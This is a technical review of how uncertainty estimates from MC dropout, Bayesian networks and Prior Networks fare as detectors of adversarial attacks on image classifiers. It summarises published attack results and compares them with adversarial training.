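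The choice of measure could explain the difference. Lekhak and colleagues define uncertainty as the variance of the network's outputs. Their values are too large to be variances of probabilities, because the variance of a single probability is at most 0.25 and the sum over four classes is at most 0.75. The outputs were therefore probably logits.

With dropout only before the last layer, the variance of a logit grows with the square of the contributions that feed into it. An attack that raises the wrong class's logit by making those contributions larger also raises the logit's variance, even as softmax confidence increases. PGD might therefore have raised the reported uncertainty by making the network more confident in its wrong answer.

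The landmine study is unusually relevant to Papernot and McDaniel's method because both measure logit variance. Its results suggest that logit variance might expose strong attacks that softmax-based measures miss. But a clear, ordinary image can also have large logits, and so a high logit variance. One noisy training image that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than the grenade had under any of the FGSM attacks. Any threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also have rejected that image. Lekhak and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and leave the choice of a threshold to future work.

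*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2025), which is mainly about bias in generative models, includes a similar test. The network tested recognises facial attributes with 89.7% accuracy on clean photographs. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 23.7%, BIM to 0.5% and PGD to zero.

They report that uncertainty from MC dropout was stable on clean photographs and rose sharply under attack, and they call it a reliable signal for flagging unusual inputs. But they describe the rise only in words and give no detection or false positive rates. A large average rise can come from a minority of images, so their result doesn't show how many attacks a detector would catch.

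The entropy of ordinary predictions still tends to fall under strong attacks. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, on 16 datasets. The attacks ran for 100 steps but could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. On most of the datasets, the adversarial images had lower entropy than the clean ones, so a detector that flagged high-entropy predictions would tend to reject clean images rather than adversarial ones. The paper calls this "uncertainty suppression" and proposes a training method to counter it.

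The attack on CLIP shows that confident errors don't require large changes to the image. A strong attack can use many steps to increase the wrong class's lead while keeping the change very small, whereas a single step of FGSM may cross the decision boundary only narrowly or not at all. A defender can therefore learn more from the number of steps and when the attack stops than from the size of the change.

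### Unfamiliar inputs without an attacker

Dropout uncertainty works much better on inputs that are unfamiliar but not adversarial. Feng and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with an equal number of clothing images from FashionMNIST and gave them to a digit classifier, which always misclassifies the clothes. They rejected the most uncertain inputs first and averaged the accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. MC dropout scored 83.9%, whereas random rejection would score 50%.

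That score is close to the maximum of about 84.7%, which is the average accuracy of an ideal detector over all rejection rates. After an ideal detector rejects a share $r$ of the inputs, up to one half, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$. Feng and colleagues give the maximum as 87.5% because they treat the rise in accuracy as linear. On CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with house numbers from SVHN, MC dropout scored 77.5%.

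A photograph of a shoe differs from a digit in many ways, and nobody has adjusted it to make the classifier confident. Good performance on such images is therefore weak evidence that a method would detect attacks. It also doesn't show whether MC dropout works better than softmax confidence, because Feng and colleagues used predictive entropy and compared MC dropout only with other Bayesian methods. Softmax confidence from a single ordinary pass might have separated the clothes from the digits almost as well.

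## Attacks strong enough to lower the uncertainty itself

Dropout uncertainty can be used to distinguish images of shoes from images of digits because nobody has altered the shoe images to make a digit classifier confident. An attacker who knows about the detector can alter an image for that purpose. The attack then has to make the classifier output a wrong class while keeping the uncertainty below the defender's threshold.

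### One image for almost every dropout setting

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. They assumed an attacker who knew the network's weights and how the detector worked, but not which neurons dropout would remove on a given run. Their first attack treated the network and the detector as one classifier with an extra class for suspicious inputs. This approach had defeated other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the adversarial images. That result made the detector look more robust than it was, because the attack's search method was at fault. The detector computes its variance from probabilities, which can differ by many orders of magnitude, and gradient descent handles such differences poorly.

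Their second attack ignored the uncertainty score. It aimed for images that the network would misclassify in the same way under most dropout settings, and low variance followed. The detector adds up the variances of the ten class probabilities and flags an image if the sum exceeds 0.02. If every pass gives the wrong class a probability of at least $q$, then

$$\text{sum of variances} \leq 0.9\,(1-q)^2$$

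For $q = 0.86$ the limit is 0.018, so the detector would accept the image however much the passes differ within that range.

The second attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it had to change the images more. On MNIST, the average L2 size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. If spread evenly over the image, these changes would alter each MNIST pixel by 13% of its range, but each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 2%.

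### Why this detector did better than the other nine

Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. That judgement depends on the CIFAR-10 results. On MNIST, evading the density score of Feinman and colleagues took a slightly larger change (3.81) than evading the dropout detector, but the density score didn't work at all on CIFAR-10.

They credited the randomness. The attacker can't predict which neurons will be missing, so the image has to fool nearly every version of the network. This is much like attacking a network with secret weights. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images that transfer between networks need about four times as large a change as those that don't, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase.

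Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who lacked the defender's weights and had to train a separate network on different data. On MNIST, 90% of the resulting images fooled the defended network, and 98% did when the average change rose to 4.23. Their black-box attack on an unprotected MNIST network had needed a larger average change, 5.1, for the same success rate, so there is no sign that dropout hinders an attacker who lacks the weights. The comparison is rough, because an image that fools many versions of one network probably transfers better. Carlini and Wagner saw the result as a success for the defence, because knowing the weights gave the attacker only a small advantage.

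Extended defensive distillation lacks this advantage because its deployed model has no randomness, so the attacker has only one network to fool. The most similar defence that Carlini and Wagner tested adds an outlier class trained on adversarial examples, and it forced them to make their changes only about 10% larger.

The detector they attacked measures softmax variance, so their result doesn't show how robust logit variance would be. An image that fools every version of the network might still have a high logit variance. But if dropout acts only before the last layer, an attacker who has the weights can calculate the logit variance exactly, despite the randomness.

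### Low uncertainty as an explicit goal

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a two-class model more than 95% confident in the wrong class without making it more uncertain than it was about the original input.

The paper applied this attack to Gaussian process classifiers because their uncertainty changes more smoothly between inputs than that of Bayesian neural networks. The tasks were small: detecting spam, distinguishing two pairs of digits, and distinguishing two pairs of clothing types. The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often ended slightly below the target, at about 94.8%.

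The attacker could also keep the uncertainty low with little or no increase in the size of the change to the input. The average size rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s versus 8s, stayed at 0.053 for 1s versus 9s, and rose from 0.006 to 0.008 for the spam filter.

Bayesian neural networks, which the attack hadn't used, misclassified many of the same inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, when Carlini-Wagner examples made on an ordinary network fooled the Bayesian networks, their uncertainty was generally high. A detector that catches attacks transferred from ordinary networks may therefore miss attacks designed against another model's uncertainty. The paper reports these results as histograms, without detection rates, so the share of attacks that a detector would miss is unknown.

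### Four Bayesian methods under the same attacks

Feng and colleagues ran a much broader evaluation in 2024. They compared HMC and MC dropout with two kinds of variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to the posterior. Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) fits a distribution over the weights, and function-space variational inference (FSVI) works with the functions the network can compute. Their attacker knew the whole model and could draw sample networks from its approximate posterior.

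The first experiment measured accuracy without any detector. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table compares MC dropout with an ordinary network of the same design.

| Dataset and network | MC dropout: clean, PGD | Ordinary network: clean, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | 99.39%, 0.52% | 99.34%, 1.10% |
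| FashionMNIST, four-layer network | 93.04%, 5.37% | 92.27%, 8.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.12%, 4.23% | 93.46%, 4.74% |

MC dropout was slightly less accurate under PGD in all three cases, though Feng and colleagues see no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. Averaging over random passes evidently didn't make the classifier more robust.

They then tested whether uncertainty could at least flag the errors. They mixed clean images with an equal number of adversarial ones and, as they had for digits mixed with clothes, rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy first. Each method's score, the average selective accuracy, is its accuracy on the remaining images averaged over all rejection rates. Random rejection scores about 50%. Feng and colleagues give the worst possible score as 12.5%, for a detector that rejects every clean image before any adversarial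 one, but this assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line. After such a detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, up to one half, the accuracy on the rest is $(0.5 - r)/(1 - r)$, so the lowest possible score is about 15.3%.

The three figures in each cell are for FGSM, for PGD, and for PGD+, which attacks accuracy first and then lowers the uncertainty.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
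|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.67%, 63.16%, 60.16% | 76.22%, 47.73%, 41.30% | Not run |
| MC dropout | 83.33%, 24.58%, 27.33% | 75.31%, 31.92%, 28.89% | 76.97%, 22.85%, 19.73% |
| PSVI | 74.98%, 35.28%, 20.28% | 62.03%, 30.68%, 24.92% | 82.38%, 19.78%, 19.89% |
| FSVI | 88.53%, 38.79%, 17.52% | 69.59%, 30.94%, 24.17% | 85.16%, 20.82%, 20.09% |

MC dropout appears to work well when tested only with FGSM. Under PGD, its score on MNIST falls from 83.33% to 24.58%, far below random rejection, because it rejects mostly clean images. This version of PGD is optimized only to cause errors and has no term for uncertainty, but as the averaged prediction becomes more confident in the wrong class, the upper limit on its entropy falls.

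Attacking the uncertainty as well made little further difference to MC dropout, whose score rose slightly on MNIST. But FSVI's score on MNIST fell from 38.79% to 17.52%. A method can therefore do better than dropout when the attack targets only accuracy, but worse when it also targets uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues also attacked the detection of unfamiliar inputs, where MC dropout had done well. They altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the network less uncertain about them. MC dropout's score fell from 83.88% to 20.01% with clothing images mixed into MNIST, and from 77.51% to 15.31% with house numbers mixed into CIFAR-10. The second score is practically the minimum, meaning that the detector accepted almost all the house numbers before any of the photographs it was meant to classify.

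### Whether a better posterior would help

HMC did best of the four methods under PGD, as one would expect if poor approximations to the posterior caused some of the failure. Its errors were also less confident. On MNIST under PGD, the average negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 4.06 for HMC and 10.42 for MC dropout.

The improvement isn't enough for a usable detector, since HMC beat random rejection under PGD on MNIST but not on FashionMNIST. It also scored 47.16%, worse than random rejection, on clothing images that the attacker had altered to look familiar. HMC is too slow for large networks, so Feng and colleagues ran it only on a network with about 100,000 weights. Nobody can yet deploy a large network with an accurate posterior to find out whether it would do better.

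### A reported 97% that fell to 2%

In 2020, Carbone and colleagues made a stronger claim for Bayesian networks, reporting that an HMC network on MNIST kept 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks, the accuracies fell to 11.62% and 2.19%. For a PSVI network, accuracy under PGD fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

The original figures already showed a symptom of masked gradients, because PGD did slightly less damage than the one-step FGSM.

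Feng and colleagues traced the failure to several mistakes. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of their averaged prediction, which usually weakens the attack. It also applied the softmax twice. The Bayesian networks' logits were so large that the softmax saturated and the gradient was rounded to zero for many images, which made the networks look robust, as a saturated softmax had done for defensive distillation. Feng and colleagues restored the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 during the attack, much as Carlini and Wagner had divided the logits of distilled networks by the temperature.

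They found a related error in code by Zhang and colleagues (2021), who had added a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. The attack took its gradient from a single random network, and its step size was thousands of times larger than the allowed change. With changes limited to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, correcting the evaluation lowered accuracy from 25.30% to 8.63% under FGSM and from 3.64% to 0.04% under PGD.

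Feng and colleagues did not dispute the theory behind the 2020 claim. Carbone and colleagues had argued that with unlimited training data, the gradient of a Bayesian network's prediction vanishes at every point on the data manifold. This can be true without protecting real networks from these attacks, because real networks have limited training data and a zero gradient at an image means only that an extremely small change has no effect. These attackers could change each pixel by 0.3.

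### Attackers can also raise the uncertainty

An attacker may want to make the network uncertain about an input it would otherwise classify correctly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops attacks that can steer a prediction, its uncertainty or the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen target. The attacker needs samples from the model's predictions and, in the main experiments, full knowledge of the model.

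They used variational inference to train a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each on MNIST. They used notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J, as unfamiliar inputs. Before any attack, the network had low predictive entropy on most digits and higher entropy on most letters. The attacker then tried to raise the entropy on the digits and lower it on the letters.

Raising the entropy of the digits was easier than lowering the entropy of the letters. Changes of at most 0.5 in the L2 norm made the digits so uncertain that entropy was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Changes of the same size to the letters also removed almost all of the difference. When Arce and colleagues kept only the least uncertain inputs, accuracy fell sharply at every threshold.

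Raising a digit's entropy is probably easier than lowering a letter's because the input doesn't have to move as far. The attacker only has to bring the digit near a border between classes, but has to move the letter well inside one class. Such a small network may also be unusually easy to attack, and Arce and colleagues didn't run this test on MC dropout.

Attackers can also exploit the detector's false alarms by raising uncertainty. Suppose a bank's cheque reader sends uncertain digits to a clerk. Someone could submit altered cheques that the network still reads correctly but with high uncertainty, until the clerks can't keep up. If the bank raises the threshold to reduce their workload, more wrong answers with moderate uncertainty get through. The detection rate on attacks that try to fool the classifier doesn't measure this risk.

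Extended defensive distillation has the same weakness in principle. Its outlier class is an ordinary output, so an attacker could target it just as they could target any digit. Papernot and McDaniel counted every adversarial input put in that class as detected, which is reasonable if the attacker wants a wrong digit but not if the attacker wants the input rejected.

Uncertainty isn't equally easy to move in every model. Arce and colleagues show this with linear regression where the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known. The variance of a prediction for an input $x$ is

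$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma^2$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ grows as training data accumulate. The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. Changing $x$ affects only the first term, and with about 700 training points and two unrelated input variables that term was too small for an attack to matter. With only ten points, the attacker could raise the variance by moving the input away from the data.

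Plenty of data didn't protect the model when the two input variables were strongly correlated, at about 0.98. The training points then lay close to a line, so the model had learned little about inputs on either side of it. Images resemble this case more than the first, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

Arce and colleagues also tested attackers with partial knowledge, using a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. An attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did about as well as one with full knowledge. The attack was moderately weaker when the attacker had only a third of the training data, and weaker still when the attacker had only the seven least informative measurements. In the simple linear model, though, an attacker with different data and a different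 prior couldn't produce the intended uncertainty at any attack strength.

### Teaching a network when to be uncertain

MC dropout gives a defender no direct control over where the uncertainty rises. A Prior Network, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, learns this from examples. In a single pass it produces a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class, and the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

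The total $\alpha_0$ indicates how familiar the input is. With three classes, the outputs (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third. The first indicates a familiar but ambiguous image, for which many networks would all give the classes equal probabilities, while the second indicates an unfamiliar image, for which the networks would give different probabilities. An ordinary softmax can't distinguish these cases, because adding the same positive amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a Prior Network, $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, so adding that amount raises $\alpha_0$.

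*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-10, with photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, as examples of unfamiliar inputs. A second version also learned to treat FGSM images as unfamiliar. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer and escaped detection. The detection threshold was set so that the share of successful attacks equalled the share of ordinary images rejected.

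Against attackers who ignored the detector, entropy from an ordinary network's softmax outputs and mutual information from MC dropout's random passes gave nearly identical results, so the random passes added almost nothing. Both measures caught FGSM images, but the two iterative attacks, BIM and MIM, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The first Prior Network let through up to 80% of the iterative attacks, and the second let through at most about 15%. Because of how the paper set the threshold, a network that lets through 15% of attacks also rejects about 15% of ordinary photographs.

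An attacker with full knowledge then tried to change the predicted class without changing the uncertainty. Swapping the probabilities of the two most likely classes would do this, because entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. The attack reached its target class almost every time on the ordinary network and somewhat less often with MC dropout. On the two Prior Networks, it reached the target 45% and 40% of the time, and only after many more steps.

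These results are encouraging but may overstate the protection. Against a Prior Network, the attack tried to reproduce the original values of $\alpha$ with two of them swapped. A real attacker needs only a wrong class and an uncertainty below the threshold, and many outputs would meet that goal. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout also failed largely because of how they formulated its goal. The transferred attacks in the same study failed even against the ordinary network, so they were probably too weak to be informative. The paper calls for tests with stronger attacks designed to evade detection.

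*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) changed both the loss and the treatment of adversarial images. The original loss could make an ambiguous image look unfamiliar. If half the images of a certain shape are 1s and half are 7s, that loss pushes the network toward a confident 1 on half of them and a confident 7 on the rest, and the network ends up lowering $\alpha_0$. The new loss averages the targets. With targets of 101 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, the best output for such a shape is 51 for the digit 1, 51 for the digit 7 and 1 for the rest, which keeps $\alpha_0$ high. Without any additional loss term, the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.7% to 7.5%, about the same as the 8.0% of an ordinary network.

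The network now learned to give adversarial images their correct class, but with higher uncertainty than clean images. If an attack still changes the predicted class, the uncertainty may expose it. This resembles Papernot and McDaniel's suggestion of combining uncertainty labels with adversarial training. Malinin and Gales report that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks that both change the prediction and evade detection take more computation against this network than against MC dropout or standard adversarial training. This slows attackers down, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples have been eliminated.

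Their tests without an attacker show that a Prior Network's performance depends heavily on the unfamiliar examples used in training. A Prior Network trained on CIFAR-100, using another set of photographs as unfamiliar examples, separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 test images with an AUC of only 0.578. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 0.765 without any unfamiliar training examples. Learned uncertainty may fail in the same way on attacks that differ from those in training.

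### Adversarial training as the comparison

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, is the standard these defences have to meet. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that after nearly a decade of research, only the robustness from adversarial training had held up at the usual attack strengths. Some other methods have mathematical guarantees, but only for much smaller changes to the image.

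More recent results support this comparison. In Xuan and colleagues' 2025 study of softmax temperature, an adversarially trained ResNet50 kept 42.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 8/255. Feng and colleagues' MC dropout network kept 4.23% with the same limit. The architectures and the number of attack steps differ, but those differences hardly explain a tenfold gap. Lee and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline from 2026 kept 51.80% on CIFAR-10 under adaptive auto attack, a stronger test than PGD.

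Adversarial training is still far from a solution, because the adversarially trained networks misclassified about half of the attacked images. It also tends to lower accuracy on clean images, and it requires the defender to generate attacks, which Papernot and McDaniel wanted to avoid.

Several groups have tried to combine adversarial training with Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues describe one such method, from Liu and colleagues in 2018, which relied on random weights to strengthen the training. Zimmermann found in 2019 that the method's robustness dropped significantly when the attacker averaged gradients over the random weights. According to Feng and colleagues, it is unclear whether the remaining robustness came from anything except the adversarial training.
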